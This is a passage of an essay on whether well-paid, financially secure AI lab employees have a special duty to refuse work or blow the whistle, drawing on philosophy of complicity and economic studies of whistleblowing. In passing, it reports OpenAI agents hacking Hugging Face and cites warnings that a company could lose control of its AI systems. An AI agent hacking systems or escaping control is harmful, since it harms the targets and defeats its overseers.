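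Some well-off engineers seem to feel that financial security stays out of reach. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) quotes one observer who very often hears people with large equity holdings ask, "What if that changes?" This fear is reasonable when most of their wealth is in one company's shares. Other people compare themselves with colleagues who have more. When Noam Shazeer and John Jumper left Google DeepMind in 2026, Fortune contrasted being "merely rich" with the generational wealth that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings might bring the two researchers. Its writer doubted, however, that money explained either departure.

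Limitless wants are less common than Ngo's remark might suggest. Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* describes an international survey that asked people how much money they would need for an "absolutely ideal" life. Those who wanted as much as possible were a minority in every country, and in 86% of countries most people said $10 million or less would be enough. But CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, reports that most American respondents wanted at least €95 million, more than twice the average paper windfall at Anthropic. People with unlimited wants also tended to be young and live in cities, like many lab employees. The survey asked about an ideal life, though, and people may need far less than that to give up a job they think is wrong.

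Ngo's observation also leaves out people who set a target, reached it and left, because they are no longer on the staff to answer the question. The surge in resignations after vesting suggests that there are many such people, at least among workers in general. Asking only those who remain will therefore exaggerate how often the threshold moves. A more informative test would have new employees write down a figure when they join, then track what they do when they reach it.

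Ngo's follow-up was about prestige. A researcher who leaves a frontier lab loses access to the newest models and a place among the people whose opinion matters most to them, and money from selling shares doesn't make up for that. Prestige could affect refusal as much as pay does, and its effect would be strongest at the companies whose work is most important.

### Believing what allows the work to continue

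When people believe their work is harmless because they want it to be, which psychologists call motivated reasoning, they see no moral reason to refuse it. In the earlier inequality, savings reduce the expected cost of refusing, but they don't restore M, the weight of the moral reasons, after motivated reasoning has lowered it.

Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind current AI, wrote in an open letter urging safety-minded staff to leave the labs that for years he had played down colleagues' arguments that the field was building something unsafe. He believed what he needed to believe "so that I could keep doing the work I loved", telling himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time. The release of ChatGPT made these beliefs too hard to maintain, and he turned to reducing the risks of AI.

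Bengio's letter is about love of the work, not money, so it can't show that high pay distorts judgement. If anything, it is a reason not to blame pay too much, since people can deceive themselves for the sake of work they would do for much less. Bengio also quotes Coxon on colleagues who accepted that the race to build AI was happening anyway and concluded that the best they could do was to make their own part of it as safe as possible. That may be true, and some thoughtful people believe it for good reasons, but it is also the most convenient belief for someone who wants to keep the job.

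Employees disagree about how much equity adds to this. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was taking a job at Anthropic. A reader asked why he felt comfortable accepting shares when his evaluation of a model might show that releasing it was unsafe. An Anthropic employee replied that they hardly noticed their own equity influencing them when they argued for things that would cost the company money. A commenter objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not having thought about the money was weak evidence. The employee agreed that this was a risk, but still felt sure that equity accounted for only a "tiny tiny fraction" of the pressure on their judgement. They thought their social circle, their stable high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know mattered much more.

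The commenter is right about the evidence, but the employee's ranking is also plausible and fits both Bengio's account and Ngo's follow-up. Equity probably matters most when the facts are unclear. Few people would knowingly accept a catastrophe to get richer, but it is much easier to decide that an ambiguous test result is reassuring when the alternative would delay a product and lower the share price.

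### Living below one's pay

Workers can limit some of these effects themselves. Carlsmith wrote that he would try to limit his lifestyle and financial commitments so that he would be very comfortable with leaving Anthropic and with its shares losing value. He acknowledged that some distorting incentive would remain. He also said in advance that if the job kept him from writing publicly as much as he wanted, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

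A low cost of living makes savings last longer and reduces the amount that counts as enough. apenwarr, a startup founder who blogs under that name, holds shares that can't yet be spent, but could retire indefinitely on savings from a long career and "modest tastes". In 2018, before starting the company, apenwarr calculated how long those savings would last and concluded that moving from New York back to Montreal would permanently remove the worry about running out. Keeping living costs low is harder for someone who supports parents or whose job exists only in San Francisco.

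Some employees give the money away. One commenter on Carlsmith's post had made a legally binding pledge to give half their Anthropic equity to charity, and expected to donate most of the rest. Donating this much removes much of the personal motive to stay but may create an altruistic one. According to the commenter, Anthropic matches donations from relatively early employees three to one, on up to half their equity. If such an employee has pledged half and leaves with $1 million unvested, charities lose the $500,000 donation and a $1.5 million match. An employee who cares about those charities might find that $2 million harder to give up than $1 million of their own.

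Carlsmith considered refusing the equity altogether, which would avoid this. He decided to accept the shares for the time being, partly to have more to donate and partly because he valued security, the freedom to choose his next job and the ability to fund his own projects. The case for financial security predicts these benefits, but he would receive them only if he stayed long enough for the shares to vest.

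### What changes when staff can sell

Selling vested shares gives employees cash they can live on without a salary, and it protects them if the company later does badly. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reports that employees of Cerebras, an AI chipmaker, learned the value of selling when its shares fell sharply in the six months after its listing.

However, people who are allowed to sell their shares may not end up with cash. The commenter who described Anthropic's donation match believed that many colleagues had spent the proceeds of earlier sales on exercising more options, because this could greatly increase what they could later donate. That may be sensible for a philanthropist, but it puts the money back into a company they might one day need to defy.

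Unlike vesting, a lock-up gives workers little reason to stay in the job, because they normally keep their vested shares when they leave. But it does give them a reason to keep quiet, since a public warning might lower the share price before they can sell. Anthropic's staggered lock-up will give some holders this reason for about a year. Under exit agreements that OpenAI dropped in 2024, departing workers who would not promise silence risked losing even their vested equity.

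Share sales don't affect unvested shares, and a company that makes a new grant each year can keep the cost of leaving at $2.5 million indefinitely. An employee can use the proceeds to pay off a mortgage, which ends that pressure, or to buy a bigger house, which can increase it. Someone who keeps raising their financial target will be no closer to it after a sale. A sale also won't change the mind of a person who stays for love of the work, for prestige or because all their friends work there, though it does remove one motive for viewing the company's prospects favourably.

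Anthropic's listing should make it easier to tell these explanations apart. If many of its employees resign or start objecting soon after they sell shares, a lack of accessible money was probably holding them back. If people who have sold enough to live on for decades behave as before, the more likely explanation is their unvested grants or reasons that have little to do with money.

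## The case that well-paid workers have a special duty to refuse

Some people think high pay gives workers less right to stay, even though it may also make them less willing to refuse. In October 2026, Bengio addressed his open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He asked them to consider honestly whether they wanted to belong to an effort "that may be pushing humanity towards the brink". He wrote that he was not judging those who stay, and he accepted that they have real reasons to, especially access to far more information and resources than the public has. But he thought the companies' safety work was doing too little to slow a dangerous race, partly because it sometimes conflicts with shipping the next model. He concluded that anyone who truly prioritises safety should leave.

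Bengio also rejected the usual arguments for racing to build AI that improves itself. One is that China must not build it first, and another is each American company's belief that it alone would use such AI morally. Bengio replied that neither country and none of the companies is ready to build it safely. But he was also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal, which had just received commitments of more than $200 million from the Canadian and German governments, and a job offer makes it financially easier to do what he asks.

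Coxon had made a similar appeal a month earlier, when he resigned from Anthropic. He asked lab researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Writers on online forums about AI risk have told staff more bluntly that they are deceiving themselves and could quit today.

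These appeals focus on the danger of the work, which would be the same if the staff were badly paid. An argument that well-paid workers have a special duty also needs a premise about the workers themselves.

### From a missing excuse to a duty

The excuse claim seems to supply that premise. If it is unfair to blame workers who lack financial security for not refusing, it may seem fair to blame those who have it. But blame requires two things:

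blame = a duty to refuse + no good excuse

Under the excuse claim, Worker B, who has $2 million in savings, can't plead hardship, though B may have another excuse, such as a visa that depends on the job. The claim doesn't establish that B had a duty to refuse. A programmer with the same savings who maintains a hospital's appointment system can't plead hardship either, but she has no duty to resign, because there is nothing wrong with her work.

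B's duty must therefore come from something else. The four main candidates are that B can afford to refuse, profits from the work, has skills the company would miss, and knows things the public doesn't.

In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) distinguishes liability, which means blaming people for harm they caused voluntarily and knowingly, from responsibility based on social connection. Under theTheory of social connection, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it, even if nobody is to blame. Her main example is the clothing trade, in which shoppers, retailers and contractors all help to sustain sweatshops, although few of them intend any harm. Young wrote about injustice rather than catastrophe, but a company that exposes billions of people to a danger without asking them is arguably treating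 them unjustly.

Gunnemyr, in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, reads Young as saying that people become responsible by taking part, and that their power, privilege, interests and ability to act with others then determine roughly what they should do. If so, B is responsible because B helps to build the AI, and B's wealth affects only how much that responsibility demands.

### Bearing the cost

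Young asked more of privileged people because they have more resources and can adapt to change without serious deprivation. The standard theory of whistleblowing rests on a similar idea. According to Ethics Sage's *When Should You Blow the Whistle*, it starts from a duty to prevent serious harm to others when one can do so with little sacrifice.

Refusing would be a small sacrifice for B, judged by its effect on B's life. B would give up $6 million but, unlike worker A, would not face hardship. People usually judge sacrifices this way, which is why $100 from a cleaner is a more generous gift than $100 from a banker.

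However, many people outside the labs could also afford to help. Gunnemyr argues that the ability to help can make people responsible even when they take no part in a wrong. He imagines a group who could greatly reduce child prostitution, although they neither buy sex nor profit from the trade, and suggests that they ought to act. By the same reasoning, an heir with B's savings who has never worked in technology may have as strong a duty as B to reduce the danger from AI, even though the heir has no job to resign from. The ability to help therefore supports a duty to do whatever prevents the most harm without too great a sacrifice. For B, that might mean refusing, or it might mean staying and giving money away.

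### Profiting from the work

Unlike the heir, B gets rich from the activity in question, and Gunnemyr includes benefit among the reasons why people who take part in an injustice seem responsible for it. But the obvious remedy for a tainted gain is to give it up. An engineer could do that by donating her whole salary, and she would still be doing the same work. A former employee who kept $5 million in shares would still be profiting, even though there would be no work left for them to refuse.

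Giving up the gain makes the most sense when the money can go to the victims. A shopper who regrets buying cheap shirts can send money to the people who sewed them. Nobody could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed everyone, so someone who profits from creating that risk can make amends only in advance, by helping to reduce it. This is a reason for AI workers to do more than donate to unrelated causes, though they could reduce the risk in ways other than refusing. People who earn several times a normal salary from an activity also have little ground to complain of unfairness if others expect more of them than of outsiders when it becomes dangerous.

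### Scarce skills and public attention

Young thought that people with more power to influence a harmful process bear more responsibility for changing it. High pay is some evidence of power, since a company has little reason to pay someone $2 million a year if it could easily hire an equally good replacement for less. But pay reflects a worker's value to the business, which may differ from their contribution to the harm. A star salesperson might earn as much as a researcher, but the salesperson's departure would probably do less to delay the next AI model.

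Some workers can also attract public attention. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon resigned, helped by AI company chief executives who called for a slowdown. In *The AI Tipping Point*, Perrigo (2026) also credits the resignation with drawing attention to AI safety.

Coxon could not have counted on this, though. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, points out that people had given similar warnings for years that went mostly unnoticed outside their own community. Lambert attributes the difference largely to timing. OpenAI's agents had recently hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI had announced a breakthrough on a famous problem about fluid flow, and more people outside the industry had begun to wonder whether they should care about AI. A researcher who resigns next year should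 expect a much smaller effect, especially if many others have resigned by then.

Senior staff may also have more power if they stay. After Coxon's announcement, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both still worked there, which made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

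### What insiders know

Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, warns in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that a company could lose control of its AI systems without the public ever finding out. In that situation, an employee might be the only person able to raise the alarm. Knowledge also removes an excuse, much as savings do. An engineer who has read the worrying test results can't plead ignorance, and neither can one who avoided them because she suspected what they contained.

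Yet much of what frightens lab staff is already public. Benton notes that the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A researcher who has only the same fears can't tell the public anything new, unlike an engineer who discovers a defect in a car's brakes. The argument from knowledge is strongest when the company is hiding something, such as a failed safety test or an unreported incident. Even then, it supports a duty to tell somebody rather than a duty to refuse. A worker who resigns without explaining why passes on little information and loses the chance to learn more.

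### Contribution and complicity

B's contribution to the wrong is a more direct reason to stop doing this job than these four facts, none of which fully explains why B should stop instead of helping in some other way. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), hold that people are complicit if they voluntarily contribute to someone else's wrongdoing and know or should know it, even if they don't share the wrongdoer's purpose. For example, an engineer who hopes a reckless launch goes well can still be complicit in it.

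*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their framework, expresses the blame for a complicit act as a formula, which in simpler letters is

blame = (R × W × C) + (R × P)

R is how responsible the person is for their own act, which depends on how voluntary the act was and what they knew. W is how bad the wrong is, C is how much the person contributed to it, and P is how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who hands over cash at gunpoint contributes to a robbery but deserves no blame, because R is zero.

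The formula has no term for pay, but financial security affects R because continuing to work is less voluntary for someone who would otherwise miss the rent. Suppose that A and B contribute equally to the same wrong and neither shares the company's purpose. Using invented scores from 0 to 1, let W be 0.8 and C be 0.1 for both, with an R of 0.9 for B and 0.6 for A. Multiplying the scores gives B a blame of 0.072 and A a blame of 0.048, two-thirds as much. A rich recruiter at the same company, with an R of 0.9 but a C of only 0.01, scores 0.0072, so people's work at a company can affect their blame more than their wealth does.

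But the formula can't settle hard cases. If the recruiter keenly supports the company's purpose, so that P is 0.5, her blame rises to about 0.46, more than six times B's. Few people would consider an enthusiastic recruiter so much guiltier than a reluctant researcher who built the system. The formula gives this result because its second part ignores both the size of the contribution and the badness of the wrong. The first part is more plausible, and it explains why wealth matters, since wealth makes B freer to stop.

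### When whistleblowing is a duty

The philosopher Richard De George proposed a rule of thumb for engineers, which *DeGeorge's Conditions* reproduces. Engineers may go public about a dangerous product if it will do serious harm and they have told their superiors, then tried every internal channel, including the board. They have a duty to go public only if they also have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to think disclosure will prevent the harm. In the version TU Delft teaches, disclosure must be likely to prevent the harm "at reasonable cost". Financial security matters here because a cost that would be unreasonable for one engineer may be reasonable for another who is more financially secure.

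A researcher may fear that the next generation of models will escape human control. If she has raised this all the way up to the board without success, De George's conditions permit her to go public. But her fear is a forecast that experts dispute, so she may have no document that would convince an impartial observer, and she can't show that speaking out would prevent the catastrophe. The conditions therefore don't oblige her to speak, however rich she is. A colleague who can prove that the company gave a regulator false test results very likely does have a duty to reveal it, if internal complaints fail and the regulator could stop the launch.

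The philosopher Michael Davis thought theories of this kind did not fit real whistleblowers well, because whistleblowers often suffer badly for speaking out and seldom prevent the harm. He based the duty on complicity instead. He held that an employee must speak out when her work "will contribute … to the wrong" unless she reveals what she knows (quoted in CIO Wiki). The duty holds even if she has little hope of success. *Obligatory Whistleblowing* (Boot, 2019) discusses a similar duty for civil servants who know of government wrongdoing.

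The two approaches differ on what people who quit should do. Michael Davis holds that only current insiders can blow the whistle, so an employee who leaves silently may have done enough, because she no longer contributes. If the aim is to prevent harm, a silent exit achieves little, and a former employee with decisive evidence should still reveal it. The second view is more convincing, because the public needs the warning just as much after she leaves. She may also still be contributing if the company keeps using her code.

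*Speaking Truth to Power?* (Jing, 2024) describes another view, in which Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola treat reporting wrongdoing as part of how an organisation corrects itself. On this view, a safety evaluator who reports a failed test is just doing her job, whether or not she is rich. Jing objects that this works only in organisations that are already fairly open, but also thinks it is unrealistic to depend on extraordinary individuals.

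### Reasons to stay

A common reply is that somebody else will take the job. Benton describes former colleagues who feel trapped because continuing risks taking part in enormous harm, but less conscientious people will replace them if they stop. In one forum discussion, a commenter who put the chance that AI kills everyone above 50% still advised against quitting, arguing that the replacement would be almost as skilled but care far less about the danger, and that a worried insider could help demand a pause once enough colleagues were ready.

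How far a replacement makes up for a departure depends on how scarce the skill is. When someone leaves a field for good, pay rises slightly, which attracts some newcomers and leads employers to hire slightly fewer people. The number of people working in the field falls by

d ÷ (d + s)

where d and s are the percentages by which demand and supply respond to a 1% change in pay. In a job that many people could learn quickly, d might be 1 and s might be 4, so the field loses only a fifth of a worker. If the skill takes years to acquire and s is 0.25, it loses four-fifths. The reply is therefore strong for the recruiter and much weaker for a leading researcher, whose high pay is itself a sign that replacements are scarce. It also does less against a charge of complicity. A getaway driver is still guilty if another driver was available.

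Safety staff have a better version of this reply, because they may do good that a replacement wouldn't. Lepora and Goodin accept that contributing to a wrong can be right if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. An aid worker who pays a militia to let medicine through may be complicit and still right to pay. A safety researcher could argue that only insiders can test a model before its release, and that someone less careful would run the tests if they left.

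It is hard to show that working at a lab is the only way to make AI safer, though. *A frontier AI company should shut down* argues that companies' safety research does little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, and that plenty of research doesn't need the newest models. Benton left to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses how dangerous AI systems are. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026) discusses New York Magazine's interviews with eight former lab employees and describes a recurring complaint that leaders listened carefully, promised to change and then didn't. People who did win changes are less likely to have left, so these accounts probably make influence from inside look rarer than it is.

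In an interview with Fortune (2026), Bengio said that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do anything positive with AI. A safety researcher who shares that belief can test it against their own record. They have a strong reason to stay if their findings delayed a release or changed how the company trained a model, but they may be adding to the danger if their main effect has been to make launches look responsible.

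Other workers deny that the work is wrong. According to Coxon, people at Anthropic understand the risks well but believe that no rival would be as responsible. Someone who believes this can expect a 10% chance of catastrophe and still think the job worthwhile. Anthropic is reducing the risk if the chance would be 11% without it, and increasing the risk if the chance would be 9%. Nobody can measure a difference that small, so reasonable people can disagree. A worker who has honestly concluded that the company reduces the risk has no reason of conscience to quit. But a worker with unvested equity also stands to profit from that conclusion, so they should keep checking it and ask people who have no stake in the answer.

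A generous worker may reply that donating the money they gave up could have done more good than refusing. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that the best ones can save a life for roughly $5,000. Ignoring tax, B would save about 1,200 lives by staying and donating the whole $6 million. To save as many people on average, B's resignation would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by about one in seven million. It might well do that, but nobody knows, and staying might also reduce the risk by more than that.

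Staying in the job and donating the pay is a serious answer to the argument from ability, which requires only that workers do the most good they can at a bearable sacrifice. It is much less convincing as an answer to the argument from complicity, since few people would accept a chemist helping to poison a river because he gave his salary to a children's hospital. It also works only for people who actually donate, and a worker who resigns can still give away any vested equity.

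The last reply is that it is unfair to leave such a heavy duty to individuals when governments and companies should be managing the danger. Young would partly agree. She thought people can meet this kind of responsibility only by acting together, because one shopper who stops buying sweatshop clothes changes nothing in the factories. She also warned that people who feel accused tend to get defensive and blame someone else, which is a good reason to avoid judging those who stay, as Bengio does. Benton adds that companies that agree to hold back together could face legal action for restricting competition, a problem that lab staff can't solve by resigning.

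But Bengio doesn't expect adequate regulation in time, and a worker's contribution can still do harm when the government has failed to act. The lack of rules is a reason for workers to organise. According to Nolan, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Fifty researchers who agreed to resign together if their company broke a specific safety promise would have more leverage than fifty who left separately over two years.

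### Quitting, or something less

Arguments for a duty to refuse seldom make quitting the first step, though most appeals to AI workers are about quitting. A worker's duty is more plausibly to take the least drastic step that would end a serious contribution to the wrong or give people a warning they need. An engineer who objects to one military contract can decline to work on it and keep the rest of the job. Someone who finds that a safety report omits a failed test should first tell the people responsible for the report. If they do nothing, the next step may be to tell the board or a regulator.

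Under the conditions for whistleblowing that TU Delft teaches, an employee may skip some internal steps if trying them all would be unreasonable given the danger to others or herself. For example, she need not spend three months on internal appeals if a dangerous product will launch in two weeks.

Quitting comes first only when a worker objects to the whole job, as does a researcher who makes models more capable but believes that building stronger models is itself reckless. Declining one task wouldn't resolve that objection, but moving to a safety team would help if the new work really reduced the danger. Someone who quits must also decide what to do next. One former employee quoted by Huxiu had four steps in mind: not wanting to take part, resigning, probably telling people, and a fourth they had no idea about.

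Asking a question in a meeting usually carries little risk, so A and B have much the same duty to ask. Their duties differ more as the risk of dismissal grows. If their manager tells them both to sign a safety report they know is misleading, neither should sign, but it would be easier to forgive A for signing.

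## What studies show about money and speaking up at work

The example of workers A and B depends on people being more willing to speak up when losing their job would hurt them less. Economists have tested the likelihood claim, that financial security makes refusal more likely, by checking whether behaviour changes after events that alter what workers stand to lose or gain. For example, governments sometimes raise or cut payments to the unemployed, courts change how much a whistleblower can win, and a housing crash can leave one employee much poorer than a colleague. None of the main studies compares workers by how much cash they had saved.

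### When losing a job costs less

Unemployment benefits make a dismissal less costly without changing the employer or its misconduct. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in these benefits in the United States and counted employees' complaints to the workplace safety regulator about individual sites. Complaints rose after the increases, as did violations and penalties, so the additional complaints can't all have been baseless.

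The effect appeared mainly in companies where the researchers judged retaliation more likely because of weak employee relations, internal controls and monitoring. This pattern follows from the earlier calculation of what a refusal costs. An extra $5,000 in benefits reduces the expected cost of complaining by $100 if the chance of dismissal is one in fifty, but by $2,500 if the chance is one in two.

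States that raise benefits may also be getting friendlier to workers in other ways, which could itself encourage complaints. Even so, the result is good evidence for the likelihood claim among ordinary workers. It is weaker evidence about principled refusal, because someone who reports an unguarded machine may be trying to avoid being injured by it.

Sexual harassment is harder to study because most of it never reaches a regulator. Dahl and Knepper (2022), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, note that at least one American worker in 28 reports harassment each year in anonymous surveys, while only one in 11,000 files a formal charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces discrimination law. That is almost 400 harassed workers for every charge. Workers have reason to fear losing their jobs if they file, since more than 43%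 of charges allege that the employer fired the worker in retaliation.

In Dahl and Knepper's model, a worker reports harassment when

p × C + (1 − θ) × p × h ≥ θ × [(w − h) − (q × v + (1 − q) × b)]

where h is the severity of the harassment expressed in money, p is the chance that the complaint succeeds, C is the compensation if it does, and θ is the chance that the employer fires the worker for complaining. The worker earns w now, has a chance q of finding another job that pays v, and otherwise receives the unemployment benefit b. The left side is the expected compensation plus the value of ending the harassment for a worker who keeps the job. The right side is the expected cost of being fired.

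If benefits fall or jobs become scarce, workers have more to lose by being fired, and only those with more serious complaints still find it worthwhile to report. A larger share of the charges filed should therefore have merit. The EEOC counts a charge as having merit if it finds reasonable cause, or if the worker obtains a settlement or other benefit. Dahl and Knepper used the share of charges with merit to detect complaints that workers had but did not file.

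In July 2013 North Carolina, whose unemployment fund was running out of money, cut the maximum weekly benefit from $535 to $350 and the maximum duration from 26 weeks to 20. The most a person could receive fell from about $14,000 to $7,000. Before the cut, 21% of harassment charges in the state had merit. Afterwards the share rose by about 7 percentage points relative to other Southern states that had not changed their benefits. The comparison covers almost 10,000 charges, but only one state made the change, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 2 to 11 points.

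Dahl and Knepper calculate that the cut prevented at least 307 complaints. North Carolina workers filed 778, so on this estimate the cut prevented 28% of the complaints they would otherwise have filed. Dahl and Knepper consider the estimate conservative because it assumes that every unfiled complaint would have failed. However, it also attributes the whole rise in merit to unfiled complaints. In the appendix to the published version, they acknowledge that employers may have allowed worse harassment once workers became more reluctant to report it, and that their data can't separate the two effects. If harassment did get worse, the cut may have prevented fewer than 307 complaints.

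The number of charges is also hard to reconcile with the estimate. It fell by about 2% after the cut, with a margin of error from a 16% fall to a 13% rise. If 28% of complaints had disappeared and nothing else had changed, it should have fallen further. Dahl and Knepper's explanation is that harassment increased, and the new complaints replaced the missing ones. National data fit this explanation, since Google searches for "sexual harassment in the workplace" rose by 150% from their 2004 level as unemployment peaked after the 2008 crisis, while formal charges changed much less. But people search for many reasons, and nobody directly observed more harassment in North Carolina.

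Earlier settlements are probably not the main explanation. They could raise the share with merit even if nobody stayed silent, if dismissed workers with less money settle sooner. But when unemployment rises, the EEOC finds reasonable cause more often, while settlements hardly change. Dahl and Knepper also analyzed North Carolina together with six states that made smaller cuts. The share with merit rose by 14% among charges that involved dismissal or retaliation. It rose by 6% among other charges, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance. We'd expect this difference if fear of being fired was keeping people quiet.

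The effect of unemployment itself was much smaller. Dahl and Knepper estimate that each additional percentage point of unemployment in a state's industry raises the share of charges with merit by 0.5% to 0.7%, so even a severe recession would raise it only slightly. The effect was larger where more managers were men, so the balance of power in a workplace seems to matter alongside money. The *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal, published the study in March 2026. The study supports the likelihood claim, though the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

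The same data are hard to reconcile with the strict claim that workers cannot refuse without financial security. Restaurants, hotels and shops produce a disproportionate number of harassment charges, and about half of the charges that the researchers could assign to an industry came from industries with below-median wages. Some of these workers complained only after losing their jobs, when they had less to fear. But nearly two-thirds of charges allege retaliation, which can happen only after someone has spoken up. It is very unlikely that all of these workers had enough savings for a long job search. Most were trying to stop their own mistreatment rather than refusing work on principle, but they took the same risk with their income.

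### Larger rewards for whistleblowers

Workers can sometimes gain money by speaking up. Under the False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the government, a private person can sue a company on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of any money recovered. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) analysed 5,138 such lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012.

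Three appeals court decisions, in 1994, 2002 and 2007, made suing more lucrative for whistleblowers in some parts of the country. The 2002 decision, for example, allowed damages to exceed the amount in the whistleblower's first complaint. After these decisions, lawsuits in the affected courts rose 6.9% relative to courts elsewhere. An average district court received about three a year, so the increase was roughly one extra lawsuit per court every four or five years.

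The additional lawsuits do not seem to have been frivolous. The Department of Justice spent 36.5% longer investigating cases in the affected courts and joined a larger share of them. More cases ended in settlements. The share of whistleblowers who complained inside the company before suing stayed about the same, although critics of reward programmes had feared that larger rewards would lead whistleblowers to bypass their employers.

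Three court decisions are a small sample, and each may have coincided with other changes in its region. Whistleblowers can sometimes choose where to sue, but Dey and colleagues found no fall in lawsuits elsewhere, which suggests that people were not simply moving their cases. The response might have been larger if more workers had known about the rewards. Heese and Leonelli (2025) explain in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that employees are often unaware of whistleblowing programmes or doubt that regulators will investigate.

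These rewards do little for financial security, because the average successful whistleblower waited four years for the money. The study therefore shows that money influences some people's decisions to report, but not that financial security makes them more likely to report.

The data on whistleblower lawsuits are more informative about the strict claim that financial security is a precondition for refusal. Ordinary employees filed about 59% of the lawsuits for which the researchers had court documents and knew the whistleblower's role, while senior executives filed 4%. Companies have far more ordinary employees than executives, so these shares don't show which group is more likely to sue. But hundreds of people without executive pay took their employers to court, and some of them presumably had little saved.

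### What happened to the people who sued

Among 897 whistleblowers studied by Dey and colleagues who had first complained inside the company, 37% said their employer fired them, 16% reported harassment and 10% reported threats. About a fifth reported no retaliation. These figures come from the whistleblowers' own lawsuits, in which they had reason to emphasise mistreatment. A company that deals with a complaint properly is also less likely to end up in court, so retaliation is probably less common among all employees who complain than in this sample.

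The whistleblowers' later careers look better than these figures might suggest. The researchers found 89 of them on a professional networking site. On average, they started a new job 1.1 years after leaving the old one, though the average for ordinary employees was 1.4 years. The next job was as good or better in 52% of cases and worse in 10%, while 21% became self-employed and the remaining profiles had too little information to judge. About eight years after the lawsuit, 58% had a job at least as good as the one they had lost.

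The researchers searched public records for 1,168 whistleblowers, but their estimate of lost income rests on only 86 of them. They matched each of the 86 with a colleague of similar age who had held a similar job at the same company. In the following years the whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3% to 8.6% lower, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year. The researchers could not see anybody's salary, so they used the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. A whistleblower whose pay halved but who kept the same house would therefore appear to have lost nothing.

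Whistleblowers were also 7.7% more likely to have a lien, a creditor's legal claim on their property, in the first year. Bankruptcies and divorces did not increase relative to the matched colleagues. Public records don't show depression or anxiety, which may be among the more serious harms.

A gap of 1.1 years is much shorter than the three and a half years Kenny and colleagues found, but neither group is typical. Kenny and colleagues found participants mainly through advocacy groups, which people tend to contact when things have gone badly, while people with an up-to-date profile on a networking site are more likely to have rebuilt their careers. A typical whistleblower's experience is probably somewhere in between. Even in 1.1 years without pay, A would spend about $132,000 on living expenses, more than twice A's savings.

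Dey and colleagues conclude that the rewards seem to make up for the financial losses, because a whistleblower can expect about $140,000. They calculate this as

18.5% × $3.8 million × 20% ≈ $140,000

which multiplies the chance of a settlement by the average settlement and the whistleblower's typical share. As with A's expected spending, the average hides the likely outcome: a successful whistleblower would receive $760,000 on these figures, but more than four-fifths would receive nothing.

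### Stock options and silence

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined whether stock options keep ordinary employees quiet, using companies that shareholders had sued for misreporting their finances. These companies granted ordinary employees more stock options while they were misreporting than in other years, and those that granted more were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations.

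The sample covered 784 cases at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. According to the finance publication CFO, misreporting companies granted ordinary staff options averaging 2.49% of their outstanding shares, compared with 1.62% at other companies. Misreporting companies where no employee blew the whistle had granted 2.44%, compared with 1.37% where one did. Fortune (2017) reports a smaller increase, 14% more options during periods of alleged misreporting, which may come from a different comparison.

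Rajgopal concluded from this that even a small increase in stock-based incentives can make an employee less likely to report wrongdoing (Athens CEO, *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few*, 2016). But a published critique, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, calls the evidence "largely circumstantial" and argues that other explanations remain possible.

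A fast-growing company might grant many stock options because it is hiring, and misreport its finances because investors expect its growth to continue. Its employees might blow the whistle less often because they are new and don't understand the accounts. Most employees also have no access to the figures that would reveal a fraud, so managers who used options to buy silence would have to pay thousands of uninformed people to influence a few informed ones.

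*How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) describes research that suggests a different interpretation, that outside monitors pay more attention to financial reporting when ordinary employees receive large equity grants. If so, problems at those companies might be discovered before an employee has to report them, which would also mean fewer whistleblowers.

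Equity could even encourage people to speak up. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* points out that shareholders benefit in the long run if somebody stops a fraud before it grows. An employee who plans to hold the shares for ten years therefore has a reason to report it early, while one who plans to sell next month has a reason to wait.

Call and colleagues' findings fit the idea that high pay makes refusal harder, because stock options add to what an employee would give up by reporting. The study concerned options, not savings, so its findings neither support nor undermine the view that savings make refusal easier.

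### Losing money on a house

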